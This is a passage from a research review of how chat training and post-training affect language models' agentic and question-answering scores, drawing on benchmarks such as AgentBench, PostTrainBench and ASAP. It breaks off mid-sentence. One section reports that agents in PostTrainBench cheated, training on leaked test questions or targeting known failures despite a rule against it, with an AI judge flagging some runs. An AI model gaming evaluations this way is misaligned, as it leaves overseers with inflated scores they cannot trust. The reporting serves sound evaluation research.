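The cause of a failure can be hard to identify, as one run in a simulated household shows. GPT-3.5 had to put a clean bar of soap on a countertop, but it kept opening and closing the first cabinet and apologising "for the confusion". The apologies clearly came from chat, but they did not cause the loop. GPT-3.5 tried to examine the second cabinet without first going to it, a mistake that a model could also make without apologising.

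GPT-4 completed the same task, but only after declaring that it had failed. That message did not end the run, so GPT-4 kept looking and found the soap on the countertop. A scaffold that stopped at the message would have recorded a failure.

AgentBench also has a result that counts against the idea that chat data is harmful in itself. Vicuna and Llama 2 chat share a base model, but Vicuna's developers tuned it on ShareGPT conversations. At 13 billion parameters, Vicuna scored 0.93 overall and Llama 2 chat scored 0.77. Liu and colleagues credit the quality of the conversations. As in the AgentTuning ablation, better chat data seems to have helped. Both models had chat training, though, so the comparison cannot show whether either would have done better without it.

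### A closer reading of 900 runs

Counting how runs end gives little information about what went wrong along the way. In *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, Roig (2025) examined by hand the complete records of 900 runs, in which three models each attempted ten scenarios 30 times. The models had to create files, extract lines of text, analyse spreadsheets and query databases. They ran without extended reasoning and could make one tool call per round for up to 20 rounds.

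Roig describes four recurring types of failure, one of which is acting before looking. Granite 4 Small, a 32-billion-parameter model from IBM, habitually guessed the names of database tables and columns instead of looking them up with the tool it had. It also failed all 30 attempts at a task that required an exact average from a spreadsheet, because it read the file and estimated the answer instead of running code. DeepSeek V3.1 ran code and succeeded every time.

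Another type of failure is excessive helpfulness. When a company was missing from a database, DeepSeek V3.1 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick sometimes used the figures of a company with a similar name, although the correct answer was zero. Roig suggests that tuning for helpfulness caused this.

Irrelevant data caused a third type of failure. In one scenario, DeepSeek V3.1 failed 10 of 30 attempts because it multiplied order amounts by prices from a table it did not need. The order amounts already contained the revenue. Granite and Maverick made the same mistake.

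The last type is fragile execution, which includes malformed calls and runaway repetition. In one run, Granite left out the closing brace of a tool call. Granite got back an error message with an instruction to make sure the request was valid JSON, the format that tool calls use. It tried 19 more times, repeating the mistake or changing something irrelevant, until it ran out of rounds.

In two of these cases, the type of failure does not clearly indicate how hard it is to fix. A more tolerant parser could have accepted the call with the missing brace, but it would not have taught Granite to use an error message. Guessing table names is an execution failure, but it was very easy to fix. Granite succeeded in 13 of 30 attempts at one database task, and in all 30 when the instructions told it to begin with the lookup tool.

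A similar hint raised DeepSeek V3.1's success rate on a harder task from 52.9% to 87.5%. The hint also included an instruction to answer zero if a company was missing, so it supplied part of the solution as well as prompting a better habit.

Roig also compared model size with post-training, using scores from the full benchmark of 19 scenarios:

| Model | Total parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Granite 4 Small | 32 billion | 58.5% |
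| DeepSeek V3 | 671 billion | 59.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion | 74.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 671 billion | 92.2% |

DeepSeek V3 and V3.1 have the same architecture, so size cannot explain the gap of almost 33 points between them. Roig credits reinforcement learning in post-training, which he believes taught V3.1 to check its assumptions and recover from errors. This supports the idea that further training can greatly improve a chat-focused model. But he acknowledges that the secrecy around post-training makes it impossible to trace behaviour to a specific method. He also did not read any of the original V3's runs, so it is unclear from the study which failures the additional training removed.

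### Which failures point to chat training?

The clearest test would be to count each kind of failure in one base model before and after chat tuning, but none of these studies did that. A weaker test is to ask whether a failure that makes no sense in the task would make sense in a conversation.

GPT-4's explanation of UPDATE passes this test, and so does asking a question when nobody is there to answer. *Beyond Ideal Instruction* (2026), a study of how models handle realistic requests, found that some models stopped early and relied on the user to clarify matters they could have worked out themselves. Substituting a similar company also passes, although a model could do this just because it didn't understand the task.

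Malformed calls are weaker evidence that chat training lowers agentic scores, because a model that has rarely seen a format may get it wrong with or without chat training. Output format affects base models too. Agentic training does not always solve the problem. Among the newer agentic models in *UniACE*, unreadable actions made up 37.8% of failures for DeepSeek V3.2 and 16.9% for Gemini 3 Flash. A mismatch between two agent formats may be enough to cause these failures.

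Any model that lacked the necessary skills would loop, get confused by irrelevant data and plan poorly. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of tool use with images, errors in planning and carrying out the workflow made up 51% of failures for a 4-billion-parameter model, 30% for a 27-billion-parameter model and 23% for Claude Opus. We would expect this share to fall if larger models were more skilled at planning and carrying out workflows, though the models may also have differed in their training.

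The most visible breakdowns seem to account for a smaller share of failures in some stronger models. *MCPMark* (2025) tested models on services such as GitHub and Notion. For GPT-5 and Kimi K2, more than 80% of failures were runs that finished normally but produced the wrong result. The figure was 66% for GPT-4.1 and 52% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which more often gave up or stopped early. We would expect this pattern if agentic training removed chat habits first, but it could also reflect greater general ability.

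Stopping too early is the hardest failure to trace to a cause. It resembles the chat habit of giving one reply and waiting, but a habit learned from chat should appear even when the context is short. *LOCA-bench* (2026) found that models rarely ended tasks prematurely when the context was short, and did so more often as it filled up.

Recent agents also often stop too early or never finish. Of 3,366 failed runs in *EngiWorld* (2026), a test of professional engineering software, 49% ended with the agent declaring the task complete and 45% reached the turn limit. *Incident-Arena* (2026) classes 26.7% of GPT-6 Astra's failures as "too early" and 31.8% as "never declared". Chat training might explain why an agent stops too soon, but it does not obviously explain why one never finishes.

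## Is question answering already close to fully elicited?

The claim that models already answer questions about as well as they can is roughly true of newer open models on familiar multiple-choice tests, where extra practice adds little. It was not true of the chat models of 2023. Even a tuned model can gain a lot when questions come in an unfamiliar form.

### Equal practice for every model

Training a model on a benchmark's own questions invalidates the test. Training on other questions of the same kind is legitimate, but it also raises the score, and some developers do much more of it than others. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. Outsiders usually can't tell how much of this training a model has had, so the paper proposes giving every model the same large amount before comparing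 scores. Later papers call this method train-before-test.

They applied it to 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. The main tests were MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They divided the models at November 2023, because developers' technical reports from about that time began to mention instruction data in pretraining, or pretraining data chosen for its effect on benchmark scores. To compare the two groups at equal compute, they fitted this equation:

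A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here A is accuracy, C is pretraining compute, r is the score from random guessing, and c is the compute at which models start to do better than guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal compute.

Newer models initially led older ones by 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 points on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same data. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics examples. Afterwards the two groups differed by about half a point on each test, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Many older models rose from chance level by ten points or more, while newer models gained comparatively little. The newer models therefore had little headroom on these tests, whereas the older ones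 had a lot.

So much practice could have elicited ability or taught it. For multiple choice, a "cloze" test can check this without any training. The model never sees a list of options. Instead, the evaluator measures the probability the model assigns to each possible answer as a continuation of the question, and counts the most likely one as its choice. The researchers ran MMLU, ARC Challenge (school science) and HellaSwag (common sense) in both cloze and standard multiple-choice form.

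| Test | Gap between newer and older models, cloze | Gap, multiple choice | Gap, multiple choice after equal practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 points | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
| ARC Challenge | 0.1 points | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 points | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |

The newer models' advantage almost disappears when the questions are not multiple choice. They were better at that format, but did not know much more than older models trained with the same compute. Training the older models on practice questions for MMLU also closed the gap on ARC and HellaSwag, so practice in the format was enough, even with different content. There is no equivalent check for GSM8K, and the 600,000 mathematics examples may well have taught the older models something new.

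Equal practice did not remove every difference. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the gap fell from 1.4 points to 0.2. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it fell only from 3.6 to 2.4. This may be partly because the practice questions mostly had four options, while MMLU-Pro questions have ten. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cut MMLU-Pro to four options, practice reduced the gap from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was no longer statistically significant.

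The hypothesis is about chat models, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also tested 36 models tuned for instructions or chat. At equal compute, the newer ones led by 6.3 points on MMLU and 15.4 on GSM8K, and practice reduced these gaps to 0.1 and 2.7. So the older models must have gained about six points more than the newer ones on MMLU, and at least twelve more on GSM8K. They suggest that developers of early chat models such as Vicuna and Llama 2 chat were trying to please human raters, and that developers started using post-training to raise benchmark scores only later.

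This is a problem for the hypothesis because its two claims, that question answering is almost fully elicited and that agentic ability is untapped, fit different years. Instruction data contained the least tool use in 2021 and 2022, but the chat models of 2023 could still improve a lot at answering questions. By the time developers had made those improvements, some were already training models to call functions, although training on long trajectories remained rare. The newer base models were also better before any chat training, so their strong scores on questions come at least partly from pretraining data, whereas the saturation claim credits post-training.

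In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) extended the method to 61 base and instruction-tuned models and 24 benchmarks, most of them multiple choice, to test whether different benchmarks rank models in the same order. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Practice raised the average tau from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks put about 88% of model pairs in the same order on average, up from 76%.

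After practice, model rankings agreed more closely for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Few rankings would have changed if all these models had already been near their ceilings on every test. The same model could be well prepared for one question-answering test and badly prepared for another. However, none of the models had more than 14 billion parameters, and some were as old as GPT-2.

### One labelled example and a majority vote

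Fine-tuning on hundreds of thousands of examples takes a lot of effort, and the result depends on which examples the evaluator picks. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned a small mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets. Its score on MATH500, a set of competition problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset.

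An alternative, test-time reinforcement-learning alignment, needs only one labelled example. In the first stage, the model attempts that problem 32 times per round, and reinforcement learning rewards the correct attempts. This mainly teaches the model the answer format the test requires.

The second stage uses the benchmark's questions but not its answer key. The model writes 32 responses to each question, and the most common final answer is treated as correct. Reinforcement learning then rewards the responses that gave that answer.

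Suppose a model solves a problem in 14 of 32 attempts, for a default score of 44%, and its wrong answers are all different. The right answer is then the most common one, so training that rewards the most common answer pushes the model towards giving it every time. If the most common answer were wrong, the same training would make the model worse. A large gain from this training across a whole benchmark therefore suggests that the model's most frequent answers were already mostly right, at least once it knew the format. Fine-tuning on worked solutions is a less clear test of existing ability, because the solutions may teach new methods.

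Wang and Heckel applied the procedure to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter base model for mathematics, and to versions of it that several groups had fine-tuned to reason. In published scores, the tuned versions averaged 27 points higher than the base model. After every model received the same alignment, the gap almost disappeared, and the base model beat several of the tuned versions. Results were similar for 1.5-billion-parameter models and across four sets of competition problems.

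A smaller comparison with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model gives an idea of how misleading a default score can be:

| Model | MATH500, published | MATH500, aligned | OlympiadBench, published | OlympiadBench, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.6% | 40.5% | 0.1% | 9.6% |
| Version tuned by reinforcement learning | 50.0% | 46.3% | 14.7% | 12.5% |
| Gap | 49.4 points | 5.8 points | 14.6 points | 2.9 points |

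A model that goes from 0.6% to 40.5% after being given the answer to a single problem almost certainly had some of the mathematical ability already. But the tuned version's score fell, which suggests the comparison should be treated with caution. The published scores came from the original papers, whose prompts and other settings may have differed from Wang and Heckel's, and those differences may account for some of the change in the gap.

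Distilled models were an exception. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which learned from the outputs of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, kept a consistent lead over the base after alignment. Wang and Heckel suggest that learning from a strong teacher can improve reasoning beyond what familiarity with the task explains. Their limit of 3,072 tokens per response may have understated the lead, since such models tend to reason at length. Several of the other tuned versions were trained by reinforcement learning, and researchers disagree about whether such training adds ability or only draws it out.

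This method trains on the test questions, though not their answers, so it could overfit to them. To check for this, Wang and Heckel aligned several models on half of MATH500 and tested them on the other half. The scores on the two halves were nearly the same. The MATH500 score also varied by less than one point across three random choices of the labelled example.

For a 0.6-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, alignment and testing took about two hours on the researchers' hardware, compared with 19 minutes for testing alone and ten hours for practice by ordinary fine-tuning. So on mathematics questions, modest effort recovered a great deal of ability from base models. The hypothesis predicts the same for agentic tasks.

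### An unfamiliar kind of question

Mathematics benchmarks are popular targets for training, so they may not be typical. Wang and Heckel also used MIMIC-CDM, a benchmark of clinical cases. The model reads a patient's history, examination findings, laboratory results and imaging reports, then chooses among four diagnoses. No training set exists, and making one would require paid work by doctors. The researchers used four labelled cases, one for each disease, for the first stage of alignment.

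Gemma-3-1B, a small open model from Google, rose from 21.9% to 42.3%. Its default score was below the 25% expected from guessing, so it barely measures the model's medical knowledge. MedGemma-3-4B-it, a medical model, rose from 69.4% to 86%. Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters roughly matched the accuracy of doctors in an earlier study.

The MedGemma result bears most directly on the saturation claim. The "it" in the model's name means its developer had already tuned it to follow instructions, yet it still gained about 17 points on a question-answering task. Wang and Heckel averaged accuracy over the four diseases, so a model that always gives the same diagnosis scores 25%. The gain therefore can't have come from learning which disease is most common.

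When Wang and Heckel skipped the labelled cases and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on majority votes alone, the model diagnosed appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses. Every vote was then nearly unanimous, so the model earned almost full reward for a useless answer. The method can sharpen a model's judgement only if the model already has some, and an evaluator would learn little from such a failure about how much ability the model had.

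### Function calling and science questions in one experiment

The evidence so far covers only question answering. To compare it with tool use, we need the same models, effort and rules for both, which *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) comes close to providing. *PostTrainBench* tests whether AI agents can post-train other models. Each agent gets a small base model, one target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on a single H100 graphics processor. It chooses its own data and training method, but may not train on the benchmark's test questions. There are four base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and seven benchmarks.

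Rank and colleagues also tested each base model without any training, and the official instruction-tuned release that its developer made from it. The averages over the four models give a rough picture of what post-training adds to each kind of task:

| Benchmark | Base model, standard prompt | Base model, few-shot prompt | Official release | Claude Opus 4.6 as trainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling (BFCL) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 85.0 | 75.9 |
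| Creative writing (ArenaHard) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 70.2 | 7.8 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 87.0 | 41.0 |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 71.5 | 24.7 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 29.2 | 5.0 |
| Health conversations (HealthBench) | 9.5 | 19.1 | 43.3 | 18.8 |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 36.2 | 25.5 |

The choice of baseline matters a lot. The standard prompt uses a chat template, which base models often fail to follow. The few-shot prompt drops the template and shows the model some examples first. On GPQA, switching to the few-shot prompt raised the average from 8.5% to 22.6%, which closed about half of the gap to the official releases. Both figures are below the 25% expected from guessing, so they partly measure how often a model fails to give a readable answer.

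The gains from official post-training over the few-shot baseline do not divide clearly into large ones for tool use and small ones for question answering and chat. Function calling gained 83 points and the science questions in GPQA gained about 14, which alone would strongly support the hypothesis. But school mathematics, which is also question answering, gained 42 points, and creative writing, a typical chat task, gained 63, although the creative writing score is a win rate against another model rather than an accuracy.

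The last column shows how much a limited effort can recover. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best overall result among the agents in March 2026, yet on most benchmarks its ten hours of training did no better than putting examples in the prompt. Function calling was the main exception, rising from under 2% to 75.9%. On GPQA, it gained about three points over the few-shot prompt, and the best average by any agent was 28.0%. Nearly all the training was supervised fine-tuning.

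In a few cases an agent's model beat the official release made from the same base. With GPT-5.1 Codex Max as the trainer, Gemma-3-4B reached 89% on function calling, while Google's version scored 67%. SmolLM3-3B reached 91%, compared with 84% for a release that Hugging Face had post-trained with tool use in mind. This happened once on GPQA, where an agent's version of Gemma scored 33% and Google's scored 31%. Rank and colleagues point out that the official models have to be good at many things, while the agents optimised for a single benchmark.

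Cheating makes some of these figures hard to interpret. An AI judge inspected the agents' code, and any run it flagged received the untrained model's score. Opus 4.6 had 12 flags in 84 runs. Eight of those flags were in its 12 runs on the short-programming benchmark, so its average of 24.7 there probably understates what training achieved.

The function-calling test had a particular weakness, because its questions were online in a file labelled "train". GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on them, and the judge caught this for three of the four base models. Opus 4.6 looked up which test questions its model got wrong and wrote training data to fix those failures. MiniMax M2.5 included all 448 GPQA questions in its training data, repeated ten times. The judge can make mistakes, so undetected cheating may have inflated some scores.

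### Later results and the official releases

By November 2026, agents had become much better at this work. *TrainExplorer* (2026) describes several cooperating agents, all running on GLM-5.2. One lists possible training strategies from more than 300 research papers. The others then change one part of the training at a time to tell which change helped.

TrainExplorer averaged 92.0% on function calling, above the official releases' 85.0%, but 31.8% on GPQA, below their 36.2%. OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, scored similarly, with 94.4% on function calling and 30.1% on GPQA. Progress since March was larger on other tasks. TrainExplorer averaged 78.5% on school mathematics, nearly double what Opus 4.6 had achieved, and 59.0% on short programs.

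Averages over four models hide an important difference between developers. A gain over a base model shows only what post-training adds. To find out whether the developers left anything behind, we have to compare the agents' models with the official releases one by one:

| Model | Function calling, official | Function calling, TrainExplorer | GPQA, official | GPQA, TrainExplorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
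| Qwen3-1.7B | 94.0% | 94.0% | 35.5% | 32.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 95.0% | 94.0% | 44.6% | 34.3% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 84.0% | 92.0% | 33.3% | 30.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 67.0% | 88.0% | 31.5% | 30.4% |

Gemma fits the hypothesis well. Google's general-purpose release scored 21 points lower on function calling than the same base model did after ten hours of targeted training, but about the same on science questions. The Qwen3 releases fit it less well because they already scored 94% and 95% on function calling, which left little to gain. TrainExplorer did not beat either score, and the best agent result on Qwen3-4B, 100% by AutoTrainess, was only five points above the official release. At least for simple calls, the shortfall in tool use depended on what each developer had trained for, and making a general assistant did not inevitably produce a large one.

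The GPQA columns are weaker evidence that the official releases are fully elicited, because the agents started from base models and mostly failed to match what the developers had achieved with far more compute. Further training of the official releases might still raise their scores. Testing this would require starting from those releases, as Wang and Heckel did with MedGemma.

These figures may also overstate the agents' performance. TrainExplorer kept the model that scored highest on the evaluator during its search, then tested it three more times on the full evaluation set. Averaging three runs reduces random noise, but it doesn't remove the advantage of selecting the model on the same benchmark. A very low average can be misleading too. Claude Code running Kimi K3 averaged only 9.7% on function calling, with zero on two of the base models. Those models also score zero untrained, so a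 flagged run would receive the same score.

### Format may matter more than whether the task is a question

Familiarity with the expected answer format explains these results better than the distinction between answering questions and taking actions. Older models did badly when they had to answer with a letter, but about as well as newer ones when the evaluator removed the letters. The small Llama model went from almost no correct answers in mathematics to 40% after practice that began with a single labelled problem. Three of the four base models in *PostTrainBench* scored zero on function calling even with a few-shot prompt, but a few hours of training brought them above 90%. In each case, the default score was low because the model rarely produced the required kind of output.

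GPQA behaves differently, probably because small models have never learned much of the science. Practice can teach them to choose one of four options, which raises their scores to the level of guessing, but it cannot supply missing facts. Small models may therefore be nearly fully elicited on GPQA in the sense that more effort helps little, not because thorough chat training has already given them high scores. Better reasoning can still help, as the official Qwen3-4B's score of 44.6% shows.

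The main difficulty for the wider hypothesis is that function calling in *PostTrainBench* is hardly agentic. Rank and colleagues used the simplest part of BFCL, in which the model gets a request and a function description, then writes one call with exactly the right values. It never has to read a result and decide what to do next. This task resembles a question with a very strict answer format, and a model could master it without being able to recover from an error or finish a long job.

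Model size is another reason for caution, since the largest model in any of these train-before-test comparisons had 70 billion parameters. A 4-billion-parameter model may know too little science for any training to help, while a much larger one may have knowledge it fails to use. Outsiders cannot run the same experiment on the leading closed models because they have no access to the base versions.

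The clinical benchmark allows a more direct comparison, which none of these studies made. It has a second version in which the model sees only the patient's history and must request examinations, laboratory tests and scans before diagnosing. Both versions cover the same diseases, so any difference in headroom between them would come from the added steps rather than medical knowledge. Wang and Heckel tested only the version that gives the model all the information at once, and left agentic tasks to future work.

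## How much agentic ability can be found in a base model?

Recent base models can fix a substantial share of real software bugs before any post-training, as long as the evaluator presents the task as text to continue. The best solve 34 to 39% of the tasks on a single attempt and about 60% within eight attempts, so post-training does not create agentic ability from nothing. It is less clear how much of this ability comes from ordinary text, because developers now often include agent trajectories in pretraining data.

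The hypothesis that chat training leaves agentic ability untapped can only hold if the model already had that ability or was close to having it. A base model is a natural place to look because it has not yet gone through chat tuning.

### Zero in a standard scaffold

Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026), in *Before They Can Solve*, ran six base models on SWE-bench Verified. Each model got an agent scaffold and the task statement, but no example of an agent at work. Five of the six solved nothing, although the post-trained versions of the same models do well:

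| Model | Base version | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.0% | 80.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.0% | 79.0% |
| Nemotron Ultra | 0.0% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 20.2% | 69.2% |
| Nemotron Super | 0.0% | 60.5% |
| Nemotron Nano | 0.0% | 38.8% |

A score of zero could mean that the model lacks the ability or that the scaffold fails to elicit it. Standard scaffolds assume that the model follows a system prompt, keeps to its own turn and writes tool calls in a fixed syntax. A base model treats an agent's transcript as a document with several speakers and continues it. When Yu and colleagues gave one base model a transcript that stopped where a tool call should begin, it wrote prose 47.9% of the time. In more than half of those cases, it also invented the tool's reply or the user's next message.

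A small follow-up test supplied the first characters of the tool call, so that the model started inside an action. The share of outputs with a readable action rose from 27% to 50%, and the share that edited the software rose from 10% to 27%. The model can't have learned to edit code from a few characters of punctuation, so part of the failure must have come from the interface.

Qwen3.5 was the exception, but its post-trained version ranked only fourth of the six. Yu and colleagues think its base version did better because it was familiar with agent formats, not because it was better at coding.

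### Agent work as a document to continue

In *APTBench*, Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025) considered it infeasible to run base models through whole agent tasks. A year later, several of the same researchers ran base models through such tasks in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The paper introduced ASAP (Agent Scaffold Adaptation for Pretraining Evaluation), which makes small changes to existing scaffolds and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

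With ASAP, a run is one growing document, with no system prompt or chat template. Each step starts with a Markdown heading, followed by the model's thinking and then a command between XML tags, which mark where the command begins and ends. When the model writes the closing tag, the scaffold stops it, runs the command, adds the output between another pair of tags and lets the model continue. This layout resembles the technical documents and command-line logs common in pretraining text.

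When the base model takes over, the document already contains three steps from a trajectory by a post-trained model, chosen at random from Kimi K2.5, GLM-5.2 and MiniMax M2.7. These steps show how the format works and may list the project's folders or open a relevant file. Every base model gets the same opening for a given task. Qin, Huang and colleagues checked that the openings did not reveal the solution, and they stopped at three steps because some longer openings included parts of the correct patch.

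ASAP also gives the model one chance to recover from each of two structural failures. If the model submits before changing any source file, the scaffold rejects the submission and adds a hint that at least one file needs an edit. If the model keeps issuing the same command, the scaffold blocks it and suggests a different approach. The scaffold never suggests a specific command or edit. A run ends after a second failure of the same kind or after 30 steps.

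### Six base models

Qin, Huang and colleagues ran six base models eight times on each task. They used two scaffolds, SWE-agent and OpenHands, for the 500 software repairs in SWE-bench Verified. The other tests were Terminal-Bench 2.1, which consists of command-line jobs, and BrowseComp-Plus, which requires searching through documents for answers that are hard to find. Each cell gives pass@1 followed by pass@8, in percent:

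| Base model | SWE-bench Verified, SWE-agent | SWE-bench Verified, OpenHands | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 7.1 / 23.0 | 4.7 / 18.2 | 12.5 / 20.2 | 14.6 / 30.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 7.4 / 24.2 | 4.0 / 14.4 | 13.8 / 20.2 | 17.4 / 32.9 |
| GLM-4.5 | 16.0 / 41.4 | 19.7 / 44.8 | 16.0 / 33.7 | 23.3 / 37.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.9 / 46.6 | 33.0 / 55.4 | 19.8 / 30.3 | 20.5 / 34.9 |
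| Qwen3.5-35B | 34.2 / 56.2 | 39.2 / 61.8 | 26.7 / 44.9 | 26.3 / 43.0 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 37.7 / 59.4 | 37.5 / 60.8 | 25.8 / 41.6 | 29.4 / 46.5 |

All of these models score above zero, but pass@8 is much higher than pass@1, so some of the ability is unreliable. With SWE-agent, MiMo solved 82 of the 500 repairs in all eight runs, while Qwen3-30B failed each one at least once.

Size does not explain the ranking. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3.5-9B beat both Qwen3-30B and GLM-4.5, which has 355 billion parameters. Qwen3-30B and Qwen3.5-35B are similar in size but one generation apart, and the newer model scored almost five times as high with SWE-agent and almost ten times as high with OpenHands. Something other than size must have changed between the generations, most likely the training data.

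Looking up answers online was not a significant factor. Of 24,000 trajectories, only 0.6% included an attempt to use the internet, and only 0.07% appeared to include a search for the official solution.

The two studies share only one model, Qwen3.5-35B, so these scores can't be read as the hidden ability behind the zeros in the NVIDIA test. Qwen3.5-35B went from 20.2% in NVIDIA's set-up to 34.2% or 39.2% with ASAP, a gain of 14 or 19 points from changing the interface and adding an opening. Qin, Huang and colleagues did not test the DeepSeek or Nemotron models, so nobody knows how those would score with ASAP.

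### The effect of the format

Qin, Huang and colleagues measured how much the layout matters by running two of the models on 100 of the repairs, three times each, with the transcript in four formats. One format was JSON, which many scaffolds require for tool calls.

| Format | Qwen3.5-35B, pass@1 | Qwen3.5-35B, pass@3 | MiMo-V2.5, pass@1 | MiMo-V2.5, pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 4.3% | 13.0% | 14.7% | 30.0% |
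| Markdown | 21.7% | 35.0% | 30.7% | 47.0% |
| XML | 27.0% | 38.0% | 38.0% | 52.0% |
| Markdown with XML tags | 33.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 59.0% |

Qwen3.5-35B scored 4% on software repair tasks with JSON and 33% with another format, using the same weights and the same tasks. An evaluator who tried only JSON would conclude that the model could barely repair software. This is a clear case of elicitation headroom, meaning ability that a model already has but that an evaluation hasn't brought out, and bringing it out took little effort.

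A further experiment tested whether training could draw out more than the format had. Qin, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned four of the base models on the same 70,000 examples and ran them in SWE-agent:

| Model | Untuned with ASAP, pass@1 | Tuned, pass@1 | Untuned with ASAP, pass@8 | Tuned, pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 7.1% | 18.7% | 23.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 7.4% | 19.6% | 24.2% | 31.8% |
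| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.9% | 24.6% | 46.6% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 34.2% | 37.5% | 56.2% | 53.2% |

The two stronger models gained only about three points from tuning, so ASAP had already brought out most of what this amount of tuning could. The two weaker models gained about twelve. After tuning, they also solved more tasks in three attempts than they had in eight attempts before, so the tuning did more than make their occasional successes more frequent. It may have taught them something new or removed an obstacle that ASAP leaves in place.

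### Valid tool calls without finished work

If format were the whole problem, a base model that wrote nearly perfect tool calls should do well. Qin, Huang and colleagues could check this on a 30-billion-parameter model of their own, because they had saved checkpoints throughout its pretraining. The training had five stages:

| Stage | New material | Context length | Solved at the end of the stage |
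|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | General text | 8,000 tokens | Below 10% |
| 2 | Higher-quality text with questions, answers and instructions | 8,000 tokens | 10.2% |
| 3 | Agent trajectories | 32,000 tokens | 27.3% |
| 4 | More trajectories, longer documents | 128,000 tokens | 30.0% |
| 5 | More trajectories, longer documents | 256,000 tokens | 30.7% |

Stage 2 fixed the interface, with the share of valid tool calls rising from 79.8% to 97.1% and 99.4% of turns readable. But only 36.3% of runs produced a patch that could be applied to the code, and about one in ten solved the task. In stage 3, tool calls stayed about as valid, while the share of runs with an applicable patch rose to 63.9%. The model also edited source files and tested its changes more often, and it got stuck in loops less often.

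This is good evidence against a simple format explanation, since a model can use its tools correctly and still be unable to turn a bug report into a working repair. The result also bears on chat training, because the questions and instructions in stage 2 resemble early chat data. They improved the interface and did not lower the agentic score, but they added little to the model's ability to finish a task.

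However, the jump in stage 3 has two possible causes, because that stage both added the trajectories and quadrupled the context length. Repair tasks quickly fill a short context, and the researchers had to extend the stage 2 model's context beyond the length it was trained on to test it at all. They did not train a version with the longer context but no trajectories, so we don't know how much of the gain came from each.

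Standard tests would have missed much of the change. In the last third of stage 3, the agentic score rose by 4.4 points, while the average on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and code rose by only 0.1.

### What post-trained models do differently

Qin, Huang and colleagues then compared two of the base models with their released post-trained versions on SWE-bench Verified:

| Behaviour | Qwen3.5-35B, base | Qwen3.5-35B, post-trained | MiMo-V2.5, base | MiMo-V2.5, post-trained |
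|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the task | 34.2% | 49.4% | 37.7% | 74.0% |
| Made a valid edit to the source | 70.0% | 79.4% | 62.1% | 96.3% |
| Tested its work | 85.9% | 96.8% | 76.8% | 99.8% |
| Revised the code after a failed test | 31.8% | 63.8% | 28.3% | 57.3% |
| Submitted explicitly | 20.6% | 52.2% | 26.8% | 89.0% |
| Left an empty patch | 22.6% | 13.0% | 34.7% | 1.6% |

The base models already perform most of the steps in a repair. They find files, edit them and run tests, but they often fail to act on a failed test or to finish. Training on finished documents might well explain both problems, but so might weak skills.

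The two base models also failed in different ways under the same elicitation method. On 100 tasks examined more closely, Qwen3.5 usually produced a patch, but only 43.6% of its non-empty patches were correct. It often edited the wrong part of the code or changed too much. MiMo's patches were correct 63.3% of the time, but a third of its runs ended with no patch, often after a long, repetitive search.

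The researchers warn that this comparison does not measure the effect of post-training, because the scaffolds differed. The base models ran with ASAP, including the borrowed opening and hints, while the post-trained models ran in the original SWE-agent. The gap also depends on the set-up. Post-trained Qwen3.5 scored 49.4% here but 69.2% in the figures that Yu and colleagues use, so its post-training probably added more than 15 points.

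Qwen3.5's base version solved 56.2% of the tasks within eight attempts, more than the post-trained version solved in one. This suggests that post-training works partly by making existing ability more reliable. But MiMo's post-trained version solved 74.0% in one attempt, far more than its base version solved in eight.

### The step that solves the task

Yu and colleagues avoided the interface problem in another way. They tested a base model at the point in another agent's successful run where the solution appeared, rather than asking it to complete a whole task.

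They collected successful trajectories from GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. They then replayed each one and ran the task's tests on the code as it stood after a given change. The decisive step is the earliest change after which the tests pass:

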